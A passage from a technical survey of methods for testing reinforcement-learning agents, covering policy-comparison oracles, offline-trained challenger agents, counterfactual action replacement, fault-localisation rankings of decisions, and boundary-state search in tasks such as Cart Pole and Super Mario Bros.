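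When both policies fail, the configuration may be impossible or merely difficult, so the result doesn't show whether a better policy would have avoided the failure. Discarding these cases makes the count of faults cautious, but it can hide real ones. If all the validation policy's failures in CARLA were in configurations where the agent also failed, discarding them would remove 35 per cent of the agent's failures in random tests. The share could be higher for a search that targets difficult configurations, so this rule may penalise the methods that are best at finding them.

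When chance affects the result, a tester using the rule can also blame the agent wrongly. Suppose the validation policy in the Cart Pole example is the best possible one. From state B, both policies fail 80 per cent of the time. If the gusts in the two runs are independent, the agent fails and the validation policy succeeds in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of paired runs. In those cases, a tester who runs each policy once would count B against the agent, although the agent's regret there is zero.

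Training a single agent can produce many policies to compare it with, because the training program can save the network at intervals. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) chose 20 of 240 saved versions of a neural policy for planning tasks. Their oracle runs up to five of them from a test state, starting with those that have beaten the tested policy most often. Because the tasks are deterministic, one run that does better than the tested policy proves that the state is a bug.

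A rival policy can be useful even if it never reaches the goal. Suppose the policy under test takes 40 moves from s to the goal and passes through t after 25 of them. A rival gets from s to t in 10 moves and then loops forever. Joining the rival's 10 moves to the tested policy's last 15 gives a solution of 25 moves, so s is a bug. To find such combinations, the extended version of the oracle stores the fewest moves known to reach the goal from each state it has visited. When it finds a shorter route from a state, it also updates the values for the states that led there.

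These oracles report no false bugs in deterministic tasks, but they can miss many real ones. In Blocksworld, Sievers and colleagues found better solutions for 69 per cent of the states that the policy had solved, about twice the share found by the best earlier oracle. But in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the saved versions confirmed as bugs only 6 per cent of the 3,076 test states from which the policy failed. The earlier oracle, which also searches for solutions directly, confirmed 73 per cent. The saved versions seem to share the weaknesses of the policy under test. The policy solved 7 of 43 Sokoban tasks on its own, and only 8 when combined with nine saved versions.

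### Training a challenger on the test logs

A tester may have no second policy and no saved versions, and for large systems, training a new agent from scratch can take weeks. He and colleagues train one from records that testing produces anyway. Their method, Delta, has three steps:

1. **Safety testing.** CureFuzz searches for failures for two hours, and Delta records every state, action and reward.
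2. **Training the challenger.** A new agent learns from these records by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of data and no further simulator runs.
3. **Optimality testing.** A second two-hour search runs the agent and the challenger from the same starting states. Delta reports an optimality issue whenever the challenger earns the higher return.

The challenger can improve on the agent it learned from by combining parts of different episodes. For example, one recorded episode may begin well and end badly, while another begins badly, passes through a similar state and ends well. An offline algorithm can learn to follow the good beginning with the good ending.

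He and colleagues compared three algorithms. Behaviour cloning (BC) imitates the recorded actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions similar to the recorded ones and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records.

The search in step 3 is a fuzzing loop with a new formula for the energy of a seed:

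energy = α × novelty + β × e^(R_c − R_a) + λ × (1 − overlap)

Here R_c and R_a are the returns of the challenger and the agent, and α, β and λ are weights. The novelty measure comes from CureFuzz. Delta measures overlap by dividing the possible states into regions and computing the share of the agent's regions that the challenger also visits. The search therefore favours unfamiliar episodes, as well as starting states from which the challenger earns a higher return than the agent or the two behave differently. The exponential term can easily outweigh the others. Unless the program rescales the returns, a lead of 20 contributes about 22,000 times as much as a lead of 10.

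The experiments covered Cart Pole, Mountain Car and three other tasks. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height and loses one point per step. In Hopper and Walker2D, robots with one and two legs earn reward for moving forward and staying upright. The table compares Delta's search with the best of three others (MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and the diffusion model), all using a BCQ challenger:

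| Environment | Issues, best other search | Issues, Delta | Gain | Distinct issues, Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 72.0 | 105.6 | 46.7% | 81.0 |
| Mountain Car | 1,959.2 | 3,752.0 | 91.5% | 58.2 |
| Acrobot | 3,869.0 | 5,450.0 | 40.9% | 467.4 |
| Hopper | 1,261.2 | 1,738.8 | 37.9% | 1,648.8 |
| Walker2D | 1,150.4 | 1,543.2 | 34.1% | 1,508.2 |

Delta found 2,518 issues per environment on average, and its average gain over the best other search was 50.2 per cent. Because every search used the same challenger and rule, the gain measures how well Delta picks starting states, not how well its oracle judges them. We should expect some gain, since the other methods don't look for starting states where the challenger is ahead. The comparison leaves out random testing, which found more failures than CureFuzz in all three of Kang and colleagues' tasks.

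Each issue is one starting state. For the last column, He and colleagues divided the possible starts into a grid and counted the cells with at least one issue. In Mountain Car, the 3,752 issues occupied only 58 cells. When they grouped the agent's runs from these starts by similarity, they found three or four patterns of behaviour.

### Why the best challenger can find fewer issues

BCQ challengers found the most issues in every environment, but they did not always earn the highest return:

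| Environment | Mean return, agent | Mean return, BCQ | Mean return, CQL | Issues, BCQ | Issues, CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 499.8 | 105.6 | 84.4 |
| Mountain Car | −129.8 | −128.2 | −126.6 | 3,752.0 | 2,144.0 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | −83.3 | 5,450.0 | 4,811.0 |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 | 3,173.8 | 1,738.8 | 875.0 |
| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 | 3,996.5 | 1,543.2 | 778.6 |

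The mean return depends on how far the challenger is ahead or behind across all starts, but the number of issues depends only on how often it is ahead. Suppose one challenger finishes a step sooner than the agent from 60 of 100 starts and five steps later from the other 40. It is 1.4 steps slower on average but reveals 60 issues. Another finishes 20 steps sooner from ten starts and ties from the other 90. It is two steps faster on average but reveals only ten issues. So a challenger that behaves differently from the agent may reveal more issues than a better one that usually behaves the same way. Something like this probably happened in Acrobot, where all three kinds of challenger had a slightly lower mean return than the agent but still revealed thousands of issues.

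Delta lets the tester require a minimum lead, but He and colleagues set it to zero in all their experiments. In Mountain Car, a challenger that finishes in 127 steps when the agent takes 128 is therefore enough to count as an issue. In Hopper and Walker2D, exact ties are rare, so a challenger that is just as good as the agent but behaves differently would be ahead from about half of all starts. Each of these starts is still a bug by Steinmetz and colleagues' definition if the environment is deterministic. But a lead of 0.01 adds as much to the total of 2,518 as a fall that the challenger avoided.

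In Cart Pole, every passing run earns the maximum return, so the agent can earn less than the challenger only if it fails. All Cart Pole issues are therefore failures, but they aren't necessarily avoidable. Delta can also report an issue when both fail, for example if the agent drops the pole after 100 steps and the challenger after 150.

### When the challenger loses

A challenger's failure to beat the agent does not confirm that the agent is near-optimal, although He and colleagues argue that it does and that the test is therefore informative whichever agent wins. A challenger that copied the agent perfectly would tie from every start, however bad the agent was. The challenger's return is a pessimistic bound on the best possible return, so if it doesn't beat the agent's return, the gap between the agent and the best policy remains unknown. He and colleagues partly acknowledge this when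 they describe Delta's count as a lower bound. They note that the challenger may be poorly trained in regions that the safety testing hardly explored.

More safety testing would not completely solve the problem. The agent is deterministic, so the records contain only one action for each state, and the challenger has to infer the results of other actions from similar states. If the agent makes the same mistake throughout a region of states, even a very large set of records from that region may contain no example of the right action.

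The repair experiment shows that a challenger's lead can greatly understate how much an agent could improve. He et al. trained the agents further on the episodes in which the challengers had done better. In Walker2D, the repaired agent had a mean return of 4,399, compared with 3,926 for the original agent and 4,004 for the best kind of challenger. The original agent's mean return was therefore at least 473 below what was achievable, but the challenger's lead was only 78. In Acrobot, no kind of challenger had a higher mean return than the original agent, yet the repaired agent finished about six steps sooner.

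The repaired agents also provide evidence about the original failures. He and colleagues ran them from the starting states in which safety testing had found failures:

| Environment | Failures, original agent | Failures from the same starts, repaired agent | Failures in a new search, repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 77.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 167.2 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Acrobot | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
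| Hopper | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
| Walker2D | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

At least 74 per cent of the failures in each task disappeared, and if the environments are deterministic, all of those were avoidable. The rest may or may not have been avoidable. The new search with CureFuzz found failures from other starting states in every task except Cart Pole, so a repaired agent that avoids all the known failures may still be far from optimal.

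To show that an agent is near-optimal, a tester needs an upper bound on the return any policy could achieve. In Cart Pole that bound is 500, so an agent that lasts 500 steps is optimal from its starting state, and the tester doesn't need a challenger policy to show it.

### Random outcomes and faulty rewards

In a noisy environment, the challenger may win a single comparison by luck. He et al. therefore ran both agents five times from each start in a version of Hopper with random wind. They reported an issue only if the challenger's returns were significantly higher at the 5 per cent level. Delta found 87.8 issues under this rule, and the next-best search found 32.4.

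In ordinary Hopper, Delta had found about twenty times as many issues in the same two hours. Each start now took ten runs instead of two, which accounts for a factor of about five. The remaining factor of about four suggests that many of the earlier issues were too small to stand out from the noise, although the windy task was also different and used a different agent. Some of the 87.8 issues may be false, because the rule doesn't adjust for the number of starts tested. With five runs per agent, it would flag about 48 of every 1,000 starts where the two agents were equally good.

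Delta compares both agents using the reward that the tested agent learned from, so any behavior that increases the return counts as an improvement, even if the reward is faulty. For example, if a challenger gets a higher return by ignoring stop signs, Delta reports an issue in an agent that stops. More runs can't correct this. A tester can add a penalty to the reward and repeat the test, but only after noticing that the penalty is missing.

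## Replacing an agent's actions to see what changes

Comparing the agent with another policy can show that the agent could have done better from some starting state, but it doesn't show which decision was at fault, because the two policies usually choose differently at many steps. To judge a single decision, a tester can change only that decision and let the agent control the rest of the episode.

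### Forcing one action

The tester picks a state s from a recorded episode and restores the simulator to it. The tester then forces an action a′ that the agent did not choose, hands control back to the agent and lets the episode finish. For comparison, the tester also runs the agent from s with its original action. If the agent always takes the same action in s, the average difference between the two outcomes over many runs estimates

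Q^π(s, a′) − V^π(s)

Researchers call this the advantage of a′. If it is positive, the agent's own choice was a faulty decision, given how the agent would have acted afterwards.

In the earlier Cart Pole example with random gusts, forcing the agent's first push from state C to be leftward reduced failures from 30 per cent to 20 per cent, so the advantage of that push is 0.10. This is less than the regret of 0.25 at C because the agent still makes the later decisions, including the bad ones. Like a rival policy's lead, a positive advantage is a lower limit on the regret, while an advantage of zero leaves the regret unknown.

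The comparison runs are essential when chance plays a part, because a second try from s may succeed even with the original action. Canale and Soulis (2026) call these runs a placebo in *ReplayRCA*. They tested language-model agents, which carry out tasks one software command at a time, on office work for a simulated online shop. After each failure, another model proposed one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restored the state before that step by replaying the recorded actions and checking that every observation matched the original. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, and the score was the difference between the two success rates.

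Reading the record of an episode is a poor substitute for such runs, at least for language-model agents. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to mark the first mistake in 47 failed programming runs. They then restarted the agent just before and just after each marked step to measure its chance of success. For 107 of the 162 marks, the measured chance did not fall at the marked step, and only 7 marks were on the step where it fell most.

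### When one change is not enough

Suppose a robot reaches a junction, s₁, turns left and falls into a pit. A right turn leads to a door, s₂, which opens only if the robot pushes it. The robot's policy is to pull it, so the robot would stand at the door until time ran out. An episode scores 1 if the robot gets through the door and 0 if it doesn't.

| Decisions the tester changes | What happens | Gain |
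|---|---|---|
| s₁ only | The robot turns right, pulls at the door and runs out of time | 0 |
| s₂ only | The robot turns left into the pit and never reaches the door | 0 |
| s₁ and s₂ | The robot turns right, pushes the door and succeeds | 1 |

The advantage of turning right at s₁ is zero, although the regret there is 1. A tester who checked every decision in the recorded episode would find nothing wrong. Resetting the simulator to s₂ would immediately reveal the mistake at the door, but the agent never visits s₂, so that state is not in its records.

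A policy is optimal if no single change of action has a positive advantage in any state. This is a standard result in reinforcement learning for ordinary tasks with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return. But the condition also covers states that the agent never visits. The tester can reach some of them by also changing a later decision after each forced action. If every episode lasts 100 steps and each step has one alternative action, adding these pairs of changes raises the number of cases to test from 100 to about 5,000, and groups of three would add more than 160,000.

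Some definitions of a decisive mistake exclude such cases. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which studies groups of language-model agents, the decisive step is the earliest one where a single correction would turn failure into success. The robot's fall has no decisive step in this sense. Canale and Soulis found 5 failures out of 62 that none of the 13 models repaired, with each model proposing one action per failure. These 5 may have needed several changes, but a single action that no model proposed might also have worked.

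A tester who has a mathematical model of the task can search efficiently over changes to several actions. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) presents a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best sequence of actions differing from the recorded one in at most k actions. The algorithm leaves the other recorded actions unchanged, but a real agent might respond differently to the new states.

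### Replacing many decisions at once

In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget and colleagues replace a random set of decisions in every episode and use statistics to work out which ones mattered. They borrow the statistics from fault localisation, a technique for finding bugs in ordinary software. A line of code that runs often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones is a likely place for the bug.

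Their method works as follows:

1. Group similar states together, so that the same state can occur in many episodes. In Cart Pole, they round the four state values and ignore their signs.
2. Run the agent thousands of times. Whenever it enters a state for the first time in an episode, replace its action with the default action with a fixed probability, such as 0.2. The choice between the two holds for that state until the episode ends.
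3. Mark each episode as a pass or a failure. In their version of Cart Pole, a pass means lasting all 200 steps.
4. For every state, count the passes and failures with the default action and with the agent's own action, leaving out episodes that never visited the state.
5. Compute a score from the four counts and rank the states by it.

Suppose 1,000 episodes visited a certain state, with these results:

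| Action in this state | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Default action | 300 | 100 |
| Agent's own action | 200 | 400 |

One of the scores, Tarantula, is F / (F + P). F is the share of failing episodes that used the default action in this state, here 300 out of 500, and P is the same share for passing episodes, 100 out of 500. The score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. It would be 0.5 if the choice of action made no difference, and it falls below 0.5 if the default does better than the agent. Ochiai divides the 300 failures with the default by the square root of 500 × 400, the total number of failures times the number of episodes with the default, which gives 0.67. Wong-II simply subtracts the default's passes from its failures, giving 200. Zoltar heavily penalises a state if some episodes pass with the default and others fail without it. (The paper labels the counts the other way round. Read literally,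 its formulas would put first the states where the agent's own action is linked to failure, which is the opposite of the ranking it describes.)

Random replacement can reveal the robot's double mistake. Suppose the default action is right at both the junction and the door, and the tester replaces each decision with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 episodes, the robot reaches the door in about 200 and gets through in about 40. The Tarantula score is about 0.14 for the junction and 0 for the door, which indicates that both of the robot's decisions are worse than the default. If the robot made three mistakes in a row, only about 8 episodes in 1,000 would pass.

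The drawback of this efficient method is that its scores describe the agent while some of its actions are being replaced with a default action. In Cart Pole, the replacement probability was 0.4. A push that hardly matters when the agent acts normally may matter a great deal when the default action keeps making the pole swing.

*RICE* (2024) describes a related method, StateMask, which trains a second network to choose the steps where random actions can replace the agent's without changing the final reward. The remaining steps are the important ones.

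### Testing the ranking with simplified policies

Nobody knows the true importance of every decision, so Pouget and colleagues check a ranking of states indirectly. They build a simplified policy that uses the agent's action only in the top-ranked states and the default action everywhere else. With a better ranking, the policy should perform well using the agent's action in fewer states.

They tried this on Cart Pole, 23 Atari video games and MiniGrid, where an agent has to find the gap in a wall to reach its goal. The default action was to repeat the previous action. The table shows what the simplified policy needed to recover 90 per cent of the original performance in some of these tasks:

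| Task | States kept, ranked | States kept, random order | Steps with agent's action, ranked | Steps with agent's action, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Cart Pole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

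Measured by the number of states, the ranking clearly beats a random order. But the states where it keeps the agent's own action are often the ones the agent visits most. In StarGunner, the simplified policy used the default action in 60 per cent of the states but in only 1 per cent of the steps. In 13 of the 17 games where the ranking recovered 90 per cent of the performance, the simplified policy still needed the agent's own action in more than 80 per cent of steps. Cart Pole is the best evidence that most of an agent's decisions can be unimportant, since the default action could replace nearly four out of five of them.

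In the other six games, the simplified policy never recovered 90 per cent of the original agent's performance, partly because it takes the default action in any state that the ranking episodes did not visit. In Boxing, 75 per cent of the states it entered were new, and it recovered only 30 per cent of the performance.

The figures also make the method look slightly better than it is. Pouget and colleagues computed all four scores and used whichever did best at each point. For each number of states, they also report the best performance reached with that many or fewer, because restoring another of the agent's decisions sometimes made the policy worse. The restored decision could send the agent down a path where it needed other decisions that were still missing, as the right turn takes the robot to a door it can't open.

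### Important decisions and wrong decisions

A high rank means that the agent's action did much better than the default, which doesn't make it the best action available. Suppose a car can brake, steer or accelerate, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 if the agent drives on afterwards. The agent steers. This is a faulty decision, because braking would be better by 0.4, but its apparent importance depends entirely on the default:

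| Default action | Success probability with the default | Effect of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Random choice among the three | 0.5 | 0 |
| Brake | 0.9 | −0.4 |

The same mistake can rank near the top, in the middle or at the bottom. A tester looking for faulty decisions should start at the bottom, where the default did better than the agent, but if the default is a poor action, the faults may be anywhere in the ranking.

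Pouget and colleagues ranked the decisions of a Cart Pole policy that averaged 200 steps by importance, then compared its actions with those of a policy that averaged 97. Their actions matched in about 64 per cent of states overall, but in 80 per cent of the top-ranked tenth. Apparently, the weaker policy had already learned most of the important decisions, and its faults were mainly in lower-ranked ones.

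The ranking also depends on the choice of default. If the default is to repeat the previous action, walking straight ahead in MiniGrid can't rank as important, because the default does the same thing. Places where the agent had to turn therefore ranked higher. In Cart Pole, a default of always pushing right would make the agent's choices look important when the pole leans left and unimportant when it leans right.

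When Pouget and colleagues switched to random default actions, most results changed little, but some changed a lot. To recover 90 per cent of the agent's performance, the simplified policy had to use the agent's action in 61 per cent of Cart Pole steps, up from 22 per cent, and in 96 per cent of Pong steps, up from 42 per cent. In Phoenix, the share fell from 97 to 71 per cent. The number of decisions that matter therefore depends on the default actions as well as the agent.

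### Ranking by causal effect and in groups

Fault-localisation scores measure a correlation in episodes where many decisions changed together. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, instead define importance by changing one step and leaving the rest of the policy alone. The causal effect of a decision is the expected return with the agent's action minus the average expected return with a random action at the same step. In a deterministic task without discounting, this equals

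Q^π(s, a) − average of Q^π(s, a′) over random actions a′

where a is the agent's own action. This is easier to interpret than a Tarantula score, because it has the same units as the return and concerns the agent as it normally behaves. But each run provides information about only one decision.

In twenty MiniGrid layouts with lava to avoid, simplified policies based on the causal ranking did about as well as those based on fault localisation. This comparison may not suit the causal ranking, because it measures which decisions matter when random actions replace all the others, while the causal effect assumes that the agent makes the others itself.

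Both rankings score one state at a time, so they can undervalue decisions that matter only in combination. Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, look for groups of states. They collect sets of decisions that were enough for success when the default replaced nearly all the others, and sets whose replacement led to failure. They then apply a method from text analysis, treating each set as a document and each state as a word, to find states that tend to be important together. They rank each group by the return of a policy that keeps only the agent's decisions in that group.

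In the Atari game Krull, one version of this method needed the agent's own action in fewer steps than any other ranking did. In Bowling, all three versions needed fewer states than fault localisation. But keeping the most frequently visited states required even fewer, and it also reached 95 per cent of the original reward with fewer of the agent's actions. Levin and Chockler chose these two games because they best suited their method. In many other games, the method beat either fault localisation or the visit-frequency ranking, but not both.

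### Tracing an unsafe run back to a fault

Jain and colleagues search directly for faults, which they define as decisions that take the agent from a state where a safe policy exists to one where none does. The result does not depend on how well the agent would have continued after a different decision.

Jain and colleagues start from a run that ended in failure and work backwards, checking whether a safe policy exists from each state. Suppose a car needs four steps to stop and hits a wall at step 60. Braking at step 56 would still have worked, but from step 57 on it is too late, so the fault is the decision not to brake at step 56. Earlier decisions don't count as faults, even if the car had been going too fast since step 30, because it could still have stopped.

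The same analysis finds the robot's mistake at the junction. A safe policy exists from s₁, since the robot could turn right and push the door, but turning left makes the fall unavoidable. The run does not include the robot's wrong decision at the door, so that second mistake stays hidden until someone corrects the first and tests the agent again.

In a deterministic task, an unsafe run that starts from a safe state contains exactly one fault, because no action leads back from an unsafe state to a safe one. If the task involves chance, the agent can take an unacceptable risk, avoid failure by luck and make another faulty decision later.

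Jain and colleagues use a search called TarjanSafe to check whether a state is safe. It tries the available actions one by one and accepts an action only if every state it could lead to is also safe. A loop that contains no failure counts as safe, because the agent could stay in it forever. The search checks the states near the crash first and stores the results, which it then uses to help check earlier states.

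The study tested neural policies on tasks such as sliding puzzles, trucks driving along a line and Cart Pole. The analysis found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. The remaining runs may have started in states from which no policy was safe, or the search may have run out of time or memory.

Jain and colleagues also tried a restricted search, in which the safe policy may depart from the agent's decisions only once per run. One departure was not enough in a considerable fraction of the states where the agent's failure was avoidable. Some of these states may resemble the robot's junction, but others may just need the same correction each time the agent repeats a loop, and each repetition counts as another departure.

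TarjanSafe can be very slow when many paths lead to the same states, because it may explore each path separately. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) proves that its running time can grow exponentially with the number of states and offers an alternative whose running time grows only polynomially. The alternative was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the original tasks and far faster at confirming safe states in a version of Flappy Bird.

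Both algorithms need a formal description of the task that lists every possible outcome of every action. They also use a worst-case standard, so they find no faults if a rare gust can topple the pole from any state.

### Chance and repeated runs

Forcing an agent to take a different action requires only a simulator, but measuring the effect takes many runs when outcomes are random. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a programming agent that succeeded after reading a test file and failed when it read the documentation instead. According to the paper, one such pair of runs does not establish what a single action caused, because the later random choices also differed.

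In state C, the forced push reduces failures from 30 per cent to 20. A tester needs about 290 runs with each action to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At that rate, checking one alternative at each of the 500 steps in a Cart Pole episode would take about 290,000 runs. About 25 of the 500 comparisons would appear significant by chance even if none of the actions made a difference. Canale and Soulis's experiment used only five runs per action, which for a case like C would give a typical error of 27 percentage points in the estimated difference. Their average over 62 failures is more reliable than the result for any single failure.

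Using the same random numbers for both actions reduces the number of runs needed to detect a difference. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023) uses a mathematical model in which the noise and the actions completely determine the states. A simulator with a key for its random draws, like the one in Betten and colleagues' test cases, can do something similar. Suppose that under identical gusts the forced push prevents a failure in 12 per cent of pairs and causes one in 2 per cent. The difference is still 10 points, but about 100 pairs are now enough to detect it. The simulator must give both runs the same gust at the same time, even after the agent's actions diverge.

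To limit the number of runs, Shen and colleagues restart a failed programming run eight times from about every fifth step, then add restarts wherever the estimated chance of success drops sharply. Four successes in eight restarts are compatible with a true chance between 22 and 78 per cent, so they use at least 32 restarts on each side of the largest drop. The method took an average of 331 restarts per failed run.

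In a deterministic environment, the drop in the chance of success at a step shows how much worse the agent's action was than its average choice there. This works only because the agent chooses at random. If the agent were deterministic too, its chance of success would be zero throughout a failed run and could not drop. In a random environment, a drop may also come from bad luck, as when a gust hits the pole just after the best possible push.

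With a complete model of the task, the tester can calculate the effect of replacing an action instead of estimating it from sampled runs. *COOL-MC* (2026) reports such a calculation for a bridge-maintenance policy. Replacing every minor repair with a major one raised the probability of exhausting the budget from about 1 in 850,000 to 1 in 45,000.

### Continuous actions

When an agent chooses a steering angle or the force of a motor, the tester can't try every alternative. Even if each of a robot's ten motors had only three settings, there would be 59,049 combinations at every step. TarjanSafe tries the available actions one by one, so it needs a finite list. McNamee and Chockler leave continuous control to future work.

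The tester can instead try a few actions, such as full steering to either side. A short change may have no visible effect, because the agent can correct it afterwards, as Pang and colleagues' driving agent usually did. Holding the forced action for a second or two would have a larger effect, but it would test a whole manoeuvre rather than a single decision. A negative result also applies only to the actions tried, so even if full left and full right both make things worse, a slight turn might have been better than what the agent did.

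## Testing in the states where a decision matters most

Checking one alternative at every step of an episode can take hundreds of thousands of runs, and most of them test decisions that hardly affect the outcome. A tester can save much of this work by first finding the states where the next action determines whether the agent stays safe or fails. Unlike the statistical rankings, the two methods below find these states from the task itself, before anyone runs the agent. One searches the simulator for a safe route and records where it passes close to danger. The other uses a mathematical model to calculate how much each decision can change the outcome.

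### Searching for the edge of danger

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) tested agents that play Super Mario Bros. They call a state unsafe if the agent must never enter it, such as one in which Mario loses a life. A state is bad if every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state from it, for example when Mario is already falling into a pit. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state. In a deterministic task, the boundary states are exactly the states where an agent can commit a fault as Jain and colleagues define it.

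The tester looks for boundary states with a depth-first search, which uses the simulator but not the agent:

1. Try an action, move to the state it leads to, and continue from there.
2. On reaching an unsafe state, or a state already visited, go back one state and try a different action. If no action is left there, go back further.
3. Stop on reaching the goal. The route to the goal, without the abandoned branches, is the reference trace.
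4. Record every state on the reference trace where the search went into a branch and had to come back.

In an example from the paper, the search first takes action a in state s₁. This leads to a branch of four states with no way to the goal, so the search returns to s₁ and takes action b. It later abandons another branch at s₇ and then reaches the goal. The reference trace is s₀, s₁, s₆, s₇, s₁₀, and the boundary states are s₁ and s₇.

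If actions have random effects, the search repeats each one often enough to see its possible results. For a result with probability p, the number of tries needed to see it with confidence c is

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this gives 22 tries. The tester has to know or guess the smallest probability in the task. The confidence also applies to each result separately, so a search with 100 such results to find would miss about ten of them.

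Some recorded states may not be dangerous, because the search also turns back when it reaches a state it has already visited. In a task with loops, it can therefore abandon a branch that was only circular. In a random environment, the reference trace may depend on luck, because the search continues from any result it has seen, however unlikely.

"Boundary" has a different meaning in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), which describes a search for pairs of nearby states on either side of the point where a driving model starts to fail. A tester can reuse Tappler and colleagues' boundary states for another agent because they depend only on the task, whereas these pairs depend on the driving model.

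### Placing the agent near the edge

To run a test, the tester replays the reference trace up to a chosen state and then hands control to the agent. The agent fails if it reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps, which was 40 in the Mario experiments. Tappler and colleagues build three sets of tests:

- **Simple:** the agent takes over at each boundary state.
- **Interval:** the agent also takes over a few steps before or after each boundary state, but always on the reference trace.
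- **Action coverage:** the tester goes back k steps from each boundary state, forces every possible sequence of k actions, and only then hands over. With five actions and k = 2, this makes 25 tests per boundary state.

If the game is deterministic, every failure in the simple and interval tests is avoidable, because the rest of the reference trace is a known way to the goal. A failure in the action-coverage tests may be unavoidable, because the forced sequence of actions can carry Mario past the last point where a jump would have saved him.

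Each agent used one of three sets of actions. The smallest, "2-moves", allowed only running and jumping to the right. "Basic" added slow running in both directions, and "right-complex" left out running left but added pressing up and down. After 80,000 training episodes, the 2-moves agent failed about 10 per cent of the simple tests and the right-complex agent about 38 per cent. All three agents failed some tests in every set. The interval tests found failures of the right-complex agent near two boundary states where the simple tests had found none.

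These percentages don't estimate how often the agents lose a life in ordinary play, because the reference trace comes from the search and the agent might never run so close to a particular pit. The right-complex agent had the fewest failures at the early boundary states, which it had practised most during training.

Agents with higher rewards usually failed less often. Across all agents, four stages of training and all test sets, the correlation between mean reward and failure frequency was −0.7. But among agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest had the lowest reward.

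Tappler and colleagues also tried to make the agents safer by giving smaller rewards for progress without changing the penalty for losing a life. In all but one comparison, the resulting agents failed more often. The right-complex agent learned to survive at one boundary state where it had previously failed, but did worse at most of the others.

### What one reference trace leaves out

In a follow-up study, *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) used boundary tests to guide repairs. They replaced the agent's action with a random one in 1 per cent of steps, so that a test also reached states slightly off the agent's usual path. About a third of 40-step runs would include at least one random action. Finding the reference trace took 8 to 153 seconds per level, and the search produced 31 tests for level 3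 and 16 for level 4.

When a test failed, the researchers trained the agent further on examples of safe play from the same part of the level. In level 3, the first repair brought the failure rate on the 31 boundary tests close to zero, but the agent still earned a low reward because it now failed in nearly every game at a point that none of the tests covered. The researchers had to find this point from the length of the agent's episodes and add examples from there before the second repair.

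In level 4, the first repair fixed most of the failed tests but made others fail, so the agent became less safe overall. After the second repair, only one test still failed, in three of the five repeated experiments. Training the original agent for another 15,000 episodes did not make it safer in either level.

### Performance tests from altered solutions

Safety tests don't detect an agent that survives but makes slow progress. To test performance, Tappler and colleagues also use the reference trace as the starting point for a fuzzer that alters sequences of actions instead of starting conditions. It inserts, removes, changes or appends actions, and sometimes joins the beginning of one sequence to the end of another. It favours sequences that visit new states, earn high rewards and waste little time. The fittest sequence from each of 50 generations becomes a fuzz trace.

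Fuzz traces serve the same purpose as a rival policy. The tester replays the first 20 actions of a randomly chosen trace and lets the agent play on from there. The tester then compares the agent's average reward with the reward from playing out the rest of the trace from the same state. Repeating this after 40 actions, 60 actions and so on places the agent in many situations it might not reach by itself.

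In tests that began early in the level, only the 2-moves agent trained for 80,000 episodes did better than the fuzz traces. No agent trained for 20,000 episodes came close. The basic agent improved little with further training, and Tappler and colleagues suggest this was because it could go left, which gave it many more situations to learn. In level 2 of the game, none of the agents matched the fuzz traces until very late in the level, after the replayed actions had taken Mario past several dangerous places.

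The search took a few minutes on a laptop and the fuzzing took a few hours, while training took several days on a computing cluster.

### Calculating the importance of every state

The distinction between bad states and others is too coarse when chance has a large effect. In the Cart Pole example with random gusts, B is not a bad state, because the pole stays up one time in five. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, instead calculate how much each decision can change the probability of staying safe. Their method, importance-driven testing, needs a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, a safety requirement such as "never touch the lava", and a threshold, the lowest acceptable probability of meeting the requirement. It repeats these steps:

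1. For every state, calculate the highest and the lowest probability of staying safe that any policy allowed by the model could have.
2. Mark a state as safe if its lowest probability reaches the threshold, and as unsafe if its highest probability is below it.
3. Stop if the two probabilities nearly agree in every state, or if the testing budget has run out.
4. Rank the states by how much the next action matters.
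5. Query the policy in the top-ranked states, which means giving each state to the network and noting the action it picks.
6. In those states, delete all other actions from the model, and go back to step 1.

The rank of a state s is

rank(s) = highest U(s, a) − lowest U(s, a), over all actions a

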